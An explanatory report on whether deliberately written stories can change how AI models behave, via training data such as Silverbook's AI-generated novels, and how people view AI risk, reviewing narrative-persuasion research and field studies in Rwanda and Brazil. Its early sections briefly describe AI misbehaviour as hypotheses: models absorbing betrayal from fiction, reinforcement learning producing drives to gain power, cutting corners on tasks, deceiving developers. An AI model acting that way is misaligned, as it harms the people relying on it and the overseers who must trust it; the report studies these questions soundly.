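# Can deliberately written stories shape AI systems and public views of AI risk?

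## The claim and the two routes it relies on

Some writers, funders and AI researchers hope that stories about well-behaved AI can change both what people believe about the risks of AI and how AI systems behave. The most literal attempt dates from late 2025, when Aaron Silverbook released five thousand AI-generated novels for anyone to download. Silverbook's *Silicon Morality Plays* describes them as retellings of popular public-domain plots with a kind AI companion added. In his *Huckleberry Finn*, for instance, the companion stays helpful to the end. He meant the books for language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from enormous collections of text, and Silverbook wanted the text used to train future models to include more good AI characters.

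Silverbook's funding pitch, *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, rests on a rough calculation. He guessed that a training set holds about a trillion words, that perhaps a billion of those are fiction about AI, and that the AI misbehaves in some 70% of that fiction. That leaves 300 million words about good AI. Generating a 100,000-word book cost him a few dollars, so about $7,000 would double that amount. The new books would still make up only 0.03% of the trillion words, so the pitch assumes that a model learns what AI is like mainly from fiction about AI, and much less from news, research papers and forum threads about it. Silverbook was not confident in the plan, and wrote in the same pitch that any plan for safe AI that depends on the internet being nice is already doomed.

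Silverbook received $5,000 from a grant programme run by Scott Alexander, who explains the background in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). Alexander belongs to the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development goes badly wrong. Critics had told the group that writing about dangerous AI might help to produce it. The group replied in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that if bad stories make bad AI, then a million stories about good AI should make good AI and solve the problem. Alexander thought he was joking, but Silverbook then applied for a grant.

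The claim is that people can change what others believe about AI risk, or how AI models behave, by deliberately writing and releasing stories about AI. Either half could be true without the other. The novels are aimed only at changing how models behave. Silverbook admitted in *Hyperstition progress report* that "to a human palate, the books still kinda suck", referring to an earlier batch of five hundred, and he was unsure that readability mattered for a model. The same grant round also funded work aimed at people's beliefs, giving $30,000 to Bengusu Ozcan, whose team at the Center for Future Generations writes AI scenarios and explains them to policymakers in the European Union.

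A single text can have a good effect on one audience, whether people or AI models, and a bad effect on the other. *AI 2027* may alert human readers to a danger and also give a model one more example of an AI that betrays its makers. The AI Futures Project thinks the benefit to people is much larger than the harm, because one more story is a tiny fraction of the training text.

Silverbook named his project Hyperstition AI. A hyperstition is an idea that helps to make itself true by spreading. The philosopher Nick Land coined the word in the 1990s at the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, according to O'Sullivan's *Accelerationism, Hyperstition and Myth-Science*. In *Hyperstition*, an interview by Carstens and Land (2009), Land gave the example of cyberspace, a fictional idea that attracted the investment needed to build it. Cyberspace became real because people acted on the idea, whereas AI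 researchers mostly use the word for ideas that come true through training data. Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies* describes this process in three steps: people write stories about AI, the stories become training data, and the data shapes what AI systems do.

### The human route

For a story to alter what happens with AI by way of its readers or viewers, five things have to be true.

1. The story reaches people, and they follow it.
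2. It changes what they believe or feel.
3. The change lasts until they have some occasion to act on it.
4. It carries over from the AI in the story to real AI and its risks.
5. It moves enough people, or the right people, to affect what companies and governments do.

Psychologists study the second premise under the name narrative persuasion, a change in beliefs, attitudes or conduct that comes from following a story. The social psychologist William McGuire divided persuasion into twelve steps, beginning with exposure to a message and attention to it, according to a summary by The Communication Initiative.

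Some people drop out at each step, and the losses multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a film reaches one adult in a hundred and changes the minds of a tenth of its viewers. If half of those still hold the new view a year later, and half of that remainder apply it to real AI systems, the film has influenced one adult in 4,000, too few for an opinion poll to detect. It could still matter if those people included a few of the officials who draft AI law. This reasoning favours a project like Ozcan's, with its small, chosen audience, over a mass release.

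The premise most particular to AI is carry-over, the idea that feelings about a fictional AI affect views of real AI. A viewer can become fond of a film's robot without changing their opinion of the companies that build language models. Stories may also change views in different directions. Scenarios for policymakers are supposed to make them take AI risk more seriously, but a story about a faithful AI friend might well reassure people. A campaigner therefore has to decide which change counts as success before asking whether stories can produce it.

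### How a language model is built

The route through machines depends on how language models learn from text. A language model processes text as tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. In symbols, training raises the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) across the training corpus, where xₜ is the token at position t. The formula is the same for true and invented sentences, so a novel can shape a model as a newspaper can.

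Developers train models in stages. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built small models from scratch and published the training details in *Alignment Pretraining*, which gives an idea of the relative size of each stage. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, used 500 billion tokens of general web text. Midtraining used 50 billion tokens from a selected mix that included longer documents, higher-quality text and a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions. Post-training then turned the model into an assistant. The model first learned to imitate replies in 2.15 million example conversations, then learned from 270,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. Commercial developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding or mathematics problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct solutions.

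A base model is one that has only been pretrained, and all it does is continue documents. To do this well, it needs some understanding of the characters in them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to represent what David wants and what he might do about it. Marks and colleagues call any character a model can simulate in this way a persona, whether it is a real person, a fictional one or a robot.

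An AI assistant is one of these characters. The developer gives the model a document written as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's lines. Post-training adjusts the Assistant's character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary of the same theory, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose psychology people can discuss even though he does not exist.

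### The model route

The path from a published story to a better-behaved AI has five premises too.

1. The story enters a training corpus.
2. The model learns from it something about what AIs do.
3. The assistant persona takes this on.
4. The effect survives post-training.
5. It shows when the model does real tasks.

A model can learn all about the Terminator without acting like it when playing the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think that models do draw on the AIs they have read about, many of the famous ones villains, because they learn early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI. Tice and colleagues use the term alignment prior for the mix of good and bad conduct that a base model expects of a given persona. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that text about badly behaved AIs worsens this mix, so that the finished model behaves worse. Silverbook's hope depends on the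 same mechanism working in the other direction.

The sharpest dispute is over how much post-training matters. The AI Futures Project holds that post-training mostly determines a model's values and that pretraining has only a minor influence. It also expects reinforcement learning on hard problems to give models a drive to succeed and gain power, whatever stories they were trained on. Citing an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, it expected this kind of training to grow from between 1% and 10% of computing effort to half by 2026. Marks and colleagues are much more supportive of the idea of good role models, but they have a related worry that longer and heavier post-training may produce models that behave less like personas. An effect that survives post-training in one generation of models could therefore disappear in the next.

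The stories would also have to change how a model behaves on real tasks. A model might choose the decent option when a test question describes an AI facing shutdown, but still cut corners halfway through a long programming job that looks nothing like a story about AI.

### Stories, other texts, and who chooses them

In this report, a deliberate story is an invented narrative that someone releases to change people or models. News reports also contain characters and events, but readers give them weight because the events happened. An argument offers reasons, which a reader can check and reject. *AI 2027* is a forecast written as a narrative, so its reception is only weak evidence of what fiction can do.

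The same caution applies to models. Tice and colleagues used synthetic documents in their experiments, which one model writes to train another. These included science fiction passages and film plots, but also research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and textbook chapters. An experiment with that mixture can test whether accounts of how AI systems behave affect a model, but it can't isolate the effect of the fiction.

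Instructions in a prompt steer a model for one conversation without changing its parameters, whereas training on a story changes them. Silverbook's next project combined training and prompting. *Special Persona Training*, his second progress report, describes forty thousand short stories about wholly benevolent, angel-like beings that the research group Geodesic used to train a model. The model was then told in a prompt that it was one of those beings. Any improvement could therefore come from the stories, the prompt, or the combination.

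The last related case is the text that a developer picks or writes to train its own models, which can include both non-narrative documents and fiction. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trains its models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of the character it wants them to have. Anthropic has also trained models on invented stories about AIs that behave admirably.

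Even if a developer's story and Silverbook's were identical word for word, their prospects would differ greatly, because the developer decides whether its story goes into the training data and at which stage. It can repeat the story, or commission thousands like it, until such texts make up a chosen share of the corpus, a practice known as upsampling. It can also remove texts that would have the opposite effect. If the results disappoint, it can change the mix and train again. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* mentions that developers could also label stories as good or bad so that the model learns which conduct to avoid.

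An outsider controls what the story says, how many copies exist and where they appear. The companies that collect and filter the text control what happens after that. When Astral Codex Ten announced Silverbook's grant, Alexander wrote that they were still working out how to get the novels into training sets. The website Hyperstition Animals invites visitors to generate essays and stories about AI that cares for animals and digital minds, then publishes them on the open web in the hope that future models will learn from them. An outsider can also write a corpus that a laboratory then chooses to train on. Silverbook's angel stories became chosen training text in this way when Geodesic picked them up.

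This difference affects how far any single experiment can support the claim. Researchers who train a model on stories put those stories into the corpus themselves. Their results can provide evidence about what the model learns and whether post-training removes it, but they can't show that a novel on a public website would have reached the corpus. Finding that novel in a company's training set would establish the first premise but not the other four. If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, there is a 33% chance that all five hold. For a developer who can guarantee the first premise, the chance rises to 41%. For an outsider with a 10% chance of getting a story into the corpus, it falls to 4%.

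## How stories change people's beliefs, and by how much

A story can affect AI policy through its readers only if it changes what they believe and the change lasts. Researchers have tested for both effects in dozens of experiments, mostly with stories about health, crime and prejudice. They randomly assign some people to a story with a message and others to an unrelated story or none, then give everyone the same questionnaire. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the story is the most likely cause.

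It is less clear why a story would change anyone's mind, since readers of a novel know that its events never happened. Psychologists have several explanations, with different implications for how to write a persuasive story.

### Absorption in the story

The best-known explanation is transportation, a reader's or viewer's absorption in a story. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) describes it as a state in which attention, imagery and feeling all focus on the story's events. Green and Brock took the idea from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who loses touch with home for a while and comes back slightly changed. Absorbed readers less readily recall facts that contradict the story, and its events may feel a little like their own experience. So the more absorbed people are, the closer their beliefs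 should move to those the story implies.

Green and Brock measured absorption with 15 questions, such as whether readers could picture the events and whether their minds wandered. Their main test story, adapted from Sherwin Nuland's book *How We Die*, is about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Nuland wanted to explain the physiology of dying, so the text makes no argument about crime or mental illness. Yet across three experiments with 440 students, more absorbed readers were more likely to think that stabbings are common, that psychiatric patients need supervision and that the world is unjust. Labelling the story as fiction or as a newspaper report made almost no difference, although many students could not remember which label they had seen.

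Green and Brock had not assigned these students to be absorbed, so they tested whether people who already saw the world as violent found the story more gripping. They had recorded the beliefs of 50 students several weeks earlier, and those beliefs did not predict absorption. They also tried to control absorption directly, in one experiment by telling some students to imagine themselves as the victim's sister and others to look for words too hard for a nine-year-old. The instructions had little effect, and several students in the second group reported that they got caught up in the story and couldn't do the task. A fourth experiment used firmer instructions and a gentler story, about a boy and his dog stranded on an iceberg. This time absorption fell, and so did agreement with the story's message.

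Many researchers have since used the same questionnaire. *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) pooled results from 76 articles and found a correlation of 0.26 between absorption in a story and beliefs that fit it, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For attitudes, meaning how favourably people judge something, the correlation was 0.44. These figures compare more absorbed people with less absorbed people, so they don't measure how much a story changed anyone's beliefs or attitudes.

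*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) gathered experiments that compared a story with a non-narrative message, such as a brochure. It estimated that less than a tenth of the story's persuasive advantage arose because people found it more absorbing. The estimate is rough because few of the experiments had measured absorption, but it suggests that absorption is only a small part of what makes stories persuasive.

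Writers still have some influence over how absorbed readers become. Van Laer and colleagues found that readers were more absorbed by stories with easily imagined plots, lifelike events and characters they could identify with. Readers' own tendency to lose themselves in stories mattered about as much as any of these. If stories must absorb readers to persuade them, Silverbook's mass-produced novels would persuade few people, since he concedes that they make poor reading.

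### Fewer objections

A smoker who reads a leaflet about the dangers of smoking can usually think of reasons why it doesn't apply to them. Michael Slater and Donna Rouner, two communication researchers, proposed that stories get around this resistance. An absorbed viewer has little attention left for objections, and raising them would spoil the enjoyment. The viewer also may not notice any attempt to persuade. If this is right, stories should have their greatest advantage with people who would reject the same message if it were argued openly.

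Green and Brock looked for this effect among readers of the shopping-mall story. They first asked students to list their thoughts, the usual method for studying responses to arguments, but the lists didn't help because students wrote things like "Horrifying", which is neither for nor against any claim about psychiatric patients. They then asked 69 students to reread the text and circle anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled about 4 passages each, and the less absorbed half about 11.

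That fits the theory, but it would also fit if people became absorbed because a story seemed true. The students did the circling after they finished reading, and there were too few of them to test whether fewer objections led to more belief change. In the articles that van Laer and colleagues pooled, absorbed people reported fewer critical thoughts, but the correlation was a modest −0.20. Van Laer and colleagues suggest that readers may still examine a story critically when its subject matters to them.

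### Characters to feel with and to copy

Readers may also come to see events from a character's point of view and share the character's feelings. Psychologists call this identification, and many of them think it explains much of why stories persuade. Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018), in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, describe a test by Igartua and Barrios, who showed people *Camino*, a film about a girl with cancer whose family's religious principles interfere with her treatment. Half of the audience answered questions about religion before the film and half afterwards. Those who answered afterwards were more hostile to religion and to Opus Dei, the Catholic organisation that the film criticises, and the effect depended on how strongly they identified with the main character.

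The same article describes a less consistent result from Slater and colleagues. An episode of the crime series *Law and Order* raised support for the death penalty, even among viewers whose politics would normally incline them against it. A film sympathetic to gay marriage did not raise support for it. The researchers thought this was because Americans were already arguing about the issue so much. A story about AI may likewise have less influence once AI is a regular subject of political argument.

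In their own experiment, Nera and colleagues found that viewers who identified more with a character also reported thinking more about the issues in the episode. Identification therefore doesn't seem to work by stopping people from thinking, which counts against the idea that audiences absorb a story's message passively. This doesn't contradict Slater and Rouner, because thinking about an issue is different from raising objections.

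In the psychologist Albert Bandura's social cognitive theory, people learn what to do partly by watching what happens to others, including fictional characters. A viewer who sees an appealing character get tested for HIV and do well afterwards has a model to copy. Health agencies and charities have commissioned many radio and television dramas on this principle. The theory implies that stories should change what people do as well as what they think, and that they should work best when a character does something the audience could do too. Many stories about AI show no such action, because their heroes are programmers or soldiers with access to the machine.

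### How large the effects are

One experiment may record answers on a seven-point scale and another may count visits to a clinic. To compare them, researchers use standardised effects. They take the difference between the average of the people who received the story and the average of those who did not, and divide it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much individuals vary:

standardised effect = (average with story − average without story) ÷ SD

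*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) is the largest meta-analysis of these experiments. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This one covers 77 experimental comparisons involving 24,380 people. The researchers excluded print, so all the comparisons used film, television, radio or podcasts. The paper appeared in October 2025, but its search for studies ended in 2020, and none of the topics it describes is AI.

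In 63 of the comparisons, the alternative to the story was an unrelated message or nothing. The average effect in these comparisons was 0.236 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true averages that fit the data) of 0.139 to 0.332.

On a hypothetical 100-point scale of concern about AI, people who have seen no film might average 50, with an SD of 20. A film with an effect of 0.236 SD would raise the average by just under 5 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the middle person in the film's audience would be more concerned than about 59% of the people who hadn't seen it, compared with 50% if the film had no effect. If one in five people would normally score high enough to count as very worried, about 27% would after seeing the film.

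An average change of 5 points could mean that everyone moved by 5 points, or that a quarter of the audience moved by 20 and the rest didn't move. The second would be much more useful to a campaign that needs a small number of committed people.

Effects were fairly similar across most of the outcomes that Rahmani and colleagues examined. Beliefs moved by 0.316 SD, intentions by 0.299, attitudes by 0.276 and behaviour by 0.21. The result for behaviour fits Bandura's theory, though its interval only just excludes zero. Two other outcomes fit less well with what campaigners hope for:

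- **Perceived norms**, meaning what people think others do or approve of, moved by only 0.058 SD, and the interval includes zero. If characters taught audiences what society approves of, this figure should have been higher.
- **Priorities**, meaning how important people think an issue is, moved by 0.163 SD, but only four studies measured them and the interval again includes zero. Many people who write about AI risk want exactly this change. They want the public to rank the problem higher.

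Rahmani and colleagues add that stories can change people's attitudes toward the issue they depict, but rarely change their broader values. A drama about a school that relies on a faulty grading system might therefore change views of automated grading without changing views of AI in general.

The average effect was much larger in laboratory experiments (0.322 SD) than in field experiments (0.112 SD). With an effect of 0.112 SD, the middle member of the audience would score higher than about 54% of people who had not seen the story, and the share of very worried people in the example above would rise from 20% to 23%. The field estimate is uncertain. Its interval runs from −0.080 to 0.303 SD, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight backfire to an effect larger than the overall average.

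People in laboratory experiments sit through the whole story with few distractions and often answer questions straight afterwards. In field experiments, they may watch at a community screening or listen at home. The gap between the two averages could partly reflect other differences, such as the subjects and countries studied. But Rahmani and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wilke and colleagues (2022) in which the same story had a stronger effect in laboratory-like conditions than in the field. For a film or novel encountered in ordinary life, the field average of 0.112 is the better guide.

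They found no difference in average effect between dramas made to persuade (0.233 SD) and ordinary entertainment (0.241 SD). But researchers mostly tested the persuasive dramas in the field and the entertainment in laboratories. If field conditions shrink effects, a drama made to persuade could still change minds more than a commercial film tested under the same conditions.

Stories seemed somewhat better at reducing prejudice against groups such as migrants and people with HIV than at changing other views, although the evidence for a difference was weak. If the difference is real, stories that try to make people fond of AI may work better than stories that try to alarm them.

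The overall average may be a little high because, when it was unclear which way a story should push people, Rahmani and colleagues recorded the size of the effect and ignored its direction. When a story has no influence, chance will make some results slightly positive and others slightly negative, and this method turns them all positive. The researchers also checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results, which usually shows up as larger effects in smaller studies. They found no such pattern.

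### Stories compared with arguments

An effect of 0.236 SD shows that a story changes beliefs more than no message does. But a campaigner choosing between a short film and a clear factual video needs to know which would change beliefs more. Finding out requires experiments that give one group a story and another group the same information without a story.

Rahmani and colleagues found 14 such comparisons. The stories did better by 0.231 SD on average, but the interval runs from −0.133 to 0.595, so the data also fit no advantage or a small disadvantage. Most of the apparent advantage came from attitudes. For beliefs, it was 0.008 SD, which is close to zero.

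Earlier meta-analyses reported a range of figures, and much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what they compared. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, compared stories with control conditions and reported correlations of 0.17 for beliefs and intentions, 0.19 for attitudes and 0.23 for behaviour. Shen, Sheer and Li (2015), in *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, found a correlation of only 0.063 across 25 studies with 9,330 people. According to Oschatz and Marker, that figure measures the advantage of health stories over non-narrative health messages, so it ought to be smaller. The usual formula for converting a correlation r into a standardised effect is 2r ÷ √(1 − r²), which assumes groups of equal size. It puts all the results on the same scale:

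| Meta-analysis | What the stories were compared with | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard | Control conditions | 0.35 to 0.47 SD, depending on the outcome |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Nothing or an unrelated message | 0.236 SD |
| Rahmani and colleagues | A non-narrative message | 0.231 SD, interval includes zero |
| Shen and colleagues | A non-narrative message | 0.13 SD |
| Oschatz and Marker | A non-narrative message | 0.14 SD at once, 0.16 SD after a delay |

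Braddock and Dillard's figures are higher than Rahmani and colleagues' newer average of 0.236 SD. Rahmani and colleagues could draw on many recent field experiments from Africa and Asia, and field experiments give smaller effects. Their laboratory average of 0.322 SD is close to Braddock and Dillard's figures for beliefs, attitudes and intentions. Braddock and Dillard's highest figure, for behaviour, comes from only five studies.

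The three estimates of a story's advantage over a non-narrative message are also more consistent than they seem, since 0.13 and 0.14 both lie well inside the wide interval that Rahmani and colleagues report. The analyses suggest that telling a story adds roughly 0.1 to 0.2 SD to the effect the same information would have without one, and that the addition may be close to zero for factual beliefs.

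Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues (2015), in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, found a similar division in research on health campaigns. Statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, whereas stories had more influence on what people intended to do. They think this is because statistics and beliefs depend mainly on reasoning, while stories and intentions depend more on feeling. On this evidence, someone who wants officials to understand how an AI system might deceive its developers would probably do better to explain it directly than to tell a story. A story might work better for getting people who already understand the problem to act.

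Applying these averages to fiction also raises two problems. First, much of the research on stories uses true ones, such as patients' accounts of their illness. In the seven fiction studies that Oschatz and Marker analyzed separately, the advantage over non-narrative messages was 0.07 SD immediately and 0.08 SD later, and both confidence intervals included zero. Labeling a story as fact or fiction made little difference in Green and Brock's experiments, but the story they used was true and written in a realistic style. An invented plot may be less convincing however it is labeled.

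Second, it is unclear how well printed stories change beliefs. Shen and colleagues found significant effects for audio and video but not for print. Oschatz and Marker found a larger immediate advantage for printed stories (0.23 SD) than for audio and video (0.08 SD), although the difference could be due to chance. Braddock and Dillard found that the medium made no difference. Rahmani and colleagues left print out, so their averages don't show how well novels or written scenarios such as *AI 2027* work.

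The main advantage of a story may be that people choose to watch it, and all of these experiments leave that out. Someone who would never open a report on AI policy might still watch a thriller about AI. Rahmani and colleagues think this could matter more than any extra power stories have to persuade. They cite several studies in which people enjoyed a story more than a factual version, including one that compared two films about cervical cancer screening. But none of the studies they pooled both compared stories with non-narrative messages and let people choose whether to watch.

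### Whether effects fade or grow

Psychologists have made opposite predictions about how a story's effect on beliefs changes in the weeks after someone reads it. According to the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, a change of mind lasts longer when people have thought carefully about the reasons for it. Readers absorbed in a story do little of that thinking, so the effects of fiction should fade quickly.

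Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, argued that the effects of fiction on readers' beliefs should grow over time. A reader may at first discount a claim because it came from a novel. Weeks later, the reader may remember the claim but have forgotten its source, and so no longer have that reason to doubt it. Psychologists call this delayed growth a sleeper effect.

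Appel and Richter had 58 people in Cologne read a story about a student's mock kidnapping. Its characters make sixteen factual claims in passing, half of them deliberately false. In one version, a character says that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Another 23 people read an unrelated story. Participants then rated their agreement with statements about these topics on a nine-point scale. The false claims lowered agreement with the truth by 0.34 points when people were asked immediately, and by 0.61 points when others were asked two weeks later. Immediately after reading, people were also less sure of their answers on topics the story got wrong than on those it got right, but this difference had mostly disappeared two weeks later.

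This result suggests that a technical error in a novel about AI, such as a claim that engineers can always switch a system off, could stay with readers. But the evidence that the effect grew over time is thin. The immediate and delayed answers came from different people, with 29 in each group. The published figures imply that the extra shift of 0.27 points is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The test that Appel and Richter report as significant also counts increased agreement with true statements in the story. They also could not tell whether readers had at first discounted the claims because they came from fiction.

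Larger collections of studies show no general sleeper effect. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.268 SD when researchers questioned people immediately, and 0.199 SD when they waited between a week and two years. The difference is not statistically significant, and the delayed effect is clearly above zero. However, the two averages come mostly from different stories tested on different people. Studies that tracked the same story over time nearly always found that its effect declined.

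Oschatz and Marker used only experiments that measured effects both immediately and later, with an average delay of about two months. The advantage of stories over non-narrative messages stayed about the same, at 0.14 SD immediately and 0.16 SD later. Oschatz and Marker interpret this as both kinds of message losing influence at the same rate, which can keep the gap between them steady for a while even as the stories' effects fade.

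The advantage may not be steady. In a separate analysis, Oschatz and Marker found that it shrank by 0.002 with each day of delay, which they treated as close to zero. If that number is in SD per day, the decline adds up to 0.12 SD over two months, which is most of the advantage.

Green and Appel (2024), reviewing the research on transportation (absorption in a story), write that stories change people "at least temporarily". The pooled evidence supports the slightly stronger claim that some of the effect usually remains weeks later, though it is probably shrinking. A single film is unlikely to influence a vote on AI law a year after its release unless something else keeps the subject in people's minds.

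### A conspiracy story that persuaded nobody

Some stories have no clear effect on people's beliefs. Nera and colleagues expected an episode of *The X-Files* to make people more inclined to believe in conspiracies. In the episode, two FBI agents discover that a global elite is using alien technology to take over the United States. The researchers showed the 44-minute episode to 78 people in Belgium, asking some about their conspiracy beliefs beforehand and the others afterwards. Those asked afterwards averaged 4.35 on a seven-point scale of conspiracy belief, compared with 4.83 for those asked beforehand, but this difference could have been due to chance.

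Nera and colleagues ran a second study with 166 people in Britain to find out whether the episode had really backfired. They used its last eight minutes and a written summary of the rest. This time they found no difference in either direction. Across the two studies, the data were 20 times as likely if the episode had no effect as if it made people more conspiratorial.

This is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. The second study had an 82% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 SD, but only about a 45% chance of detecting one of 0.236 SD, the average in the later meta-analysis. Rahmani and colleagues included this work in their analysis, so it is already part of their average.

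The result is still hard to explain with theories that put absorption first, because people enjoyed the episode, rating it around 4.8 out of 7, but didn't adopt its ideas. Nera and colleagues suggest several reasons. The plot was far from anything in viewers' lives, and viewers thought the parts about aliens had little basis in fact. Many people look down on conspiracy theories, and putting one in an entertainment programme may have made it seem sillier. The characters also gave no evidence that would count in the real world. In an earlier study, by contrast, Oliver Stone's film *JFK* changed viewers' beliefs about the Kennedy assassination. It had no supernatural elements, and Stone presented it as the result of serious investigation.

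If these explanations are right, a thriller in which a machine suddenly takes over the world has much the same handicaps as *The X-Files*. A story would have a better chance of persuading readers if it showed a believable AI system failing in a workplace they recognise and gave them reasons to think it could really happen. This is a guess, because Nera and colleagues did not vary the plausibility of the plot.

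They did find a connection between conspiracy beliefs and the episode, but it seemed to run in the other direction. People who already tended to believe in conspiracies found the plot more plausible, and so enjoyed it more. A survey could therefore find that fans of conspiracy fiction are more inclined than other people to believe in conspiracies, even if the fiction had never changed anyone's mind.

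## What fiction has done to real audiences

A campaign to change minds about AI would have to work on people who listen or watch at home for months, while neighbours, news and other programmes compete for their attention. In most of the experiments behind the averages, people see one film and fill in one questionnaire. In Rwanda and Brazil, however, researchers have measured how soap operas affected audiences who followed them for a year or longer.

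### A reconciliation drama in Rwanda

In 1994 a genocide in Rwanda killed about three-quarters of the country's Tutsi minority in three months. The radio station RTLM had encouraged it with anti-Tutsi jokes and commentary. Ten years later LaBenevolencija, a non-governmental organisation, used a radio soap opera, *Musekeweya* (*New Dawn*), to discourage such violence. It is about two neighbouring communities that stand for Hutus and Tutsis, because censors would not have allowed the writers to mention ethnicity. Land runs short, the government favours one community, and violence follows. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace. Other characters state the lessons outright. A wise man, for example, tells community leaders what causes violence.

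Paluck, in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, tested the programme on 480 adults in twelve communities. She matched the communities in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to hear *New Dawn*, while the other heard *Urunana*, a soap opera about AIDS and reproductive health. Every month for a year, research assistants brought a stereo and drinks and played four 20-minute episodes, about 16 hours in all. Between 35 and 40 of the 40 participants in each community came each time. They shouted encouragement to the lovers and cried out when a character was beaten.

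*New Dawn* teaches that violence builds up gradually, that bystanders share responsibility for it and that people can recover from trauma. At the end of the year, its listeners were about as likely as the other set of listeners to accept the first two lessons, and slightly less likely to accept the third. In group discussions, they also blamed violence on "evil people" more often (17% of comments, against 5%), although the programme had tried to correct that idea.

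*New Dawn* listeners did change their views of how Rwandans behave, or ought to behave. Paluck calls these views perceived norms, and four of the five she asked about moved in the intended direction. Listeners were more willing to say people should speak up when they disagree and should talk about painful experiences. They were also less likely to say they would tell their children to marry within their own group. Paluck estimated that the programme would lower the chance of giving that advice from 50% to about 40%.

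Paluck concludes that the drama changed norms but not personal beliefs, but her questions don't separate the two very cleanly. She counts "It is naive to trust" as a norm, although it could easily be read as a belief. She also counts the statement about advising one's children, which describes the speaker's own conduct. She measures each norm with a single statement, and she asks for a replication with several questions per topic.

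The best evidence of a change comes from a discussion the participants thought was off the record. At the farewell party, the researchers gave each community a stereo and a set of tapes and asked the group to decide how to share them. The first person to speak usually proposed handing everything to the village authority. Nobody suggested an alternative in five of the six communities that had heard the health drama, but somebody did in five of the six that had heard *New Dawn*, for instance by proposing that the group elect one of its members to look after the stereo. Twelve conversations are a small sample, although Paluck estimates a 2% probability that such differences in dissent and cooperative remarks would occur by chance.

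Paluck and Green (2009), in *Deference, Dissent, and Dispute Resolution*, report the same pattern. The programme had little effect on many beliefs and attitudes, but it substantially affected listeners' willingness to dissent and how they solved communal problems. According to *Using Media to Change Norms and Behaviors in Post-Genocide Rwanda*, by the research centre J-PAL, the evaluation covered 556 people and involved a year of exposure across 14 sites. The evaluation seems to draw on largely the same fieldwork, so it is weak independent confirmation.

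The pooled experiments of Rahmani and colleagues show the opposite pattern, with a clear average effect on beliefs and almost none on perceived norms. Group listening may explain part of the difference, because someone who hears a drama with forty neighbours also hears them cheer and so learns what they approve of. The health drama's audience listened in groups too, so group listening alone did not produce the result, but the reconciliation drama might have had much less effect on people listening alone. It also promoted some norms that Rwandans traditionally held, such as valuing marriage between groups. A novel that people read alone, about machines they have no established norms for treating, would have neither advantage.

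Paluck's explanation for the unchanged beliefs is more encouraging for writers about AI. These listeners had lived through the events the drama was about, and 69% said they had lost at least one relative in 1994. Many objected to the lesson that violence does not come suddenly. They remembered tension building beforehand, but the killing had taken them by surprise. One said it "fell upon us like a sudden rain". Paluck cites earlier research in which people examined stories more critically when the plots overlapped with their own lives. Few people remember an AI system deceiving its makers, so they have less experience to weigh against a story about one. But Nera and colleagues suspected that *The X-Files* failed to persuade viewers because its plot was so far from everyday life. Both explanations could be right if an unfamiliar subject makes a story harder to contradict but easier to dismiss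 as fantasy.

### Small families on Brazilian television

Brazil's total fertility rate fell from 6.3 births per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, although the government never adopted a population-control policy and for a time banned advertisements for contraceptives. Meanwhile, the share of households with a television rose from 8% in 1970 to 81% in 1991, and most of the population watched the evening soap operas, or *novelas*, of a single network, Rede Globo.

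Families in these programmes looked very different from their viewers' families. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, catalogued 115 novelas from 1965 to 1999. Of the leading female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one.

No one assigned Brazilians to watch novelas at random, so La Ferrara and colleagues used the spread of Globo's signal as a natural experiment. It reached 4 of the country's 3,659 census areas by 1970, about 1,300 by 1980 and 3,147 by 1991. They then estimated an equation of this form:

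births per woman = area effect + year effect + β × signal + effects of wealth, education and other measured factors

The signal variable is 1 if an area receives Globo in that year and 0 otherwise. The area effect accounts for lasting differences between places, such as Globo's early arrival in richer cities, where women already had fewer children. The year effect accounts for the decline in births that was happening everywhere. β is the change in births that accompanied the signal, beyond what the other terms explain.

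The arrival of Globo's signal lowered fertility by an estimated 0.03 births per woman. The average across areas fell from 2.98 to 2.36 between 1970 and 1991, so on these figures Globo accounts for roughly a twentieth of the decline. However, the measure responds slowly because it includes children born before the signal arrived.

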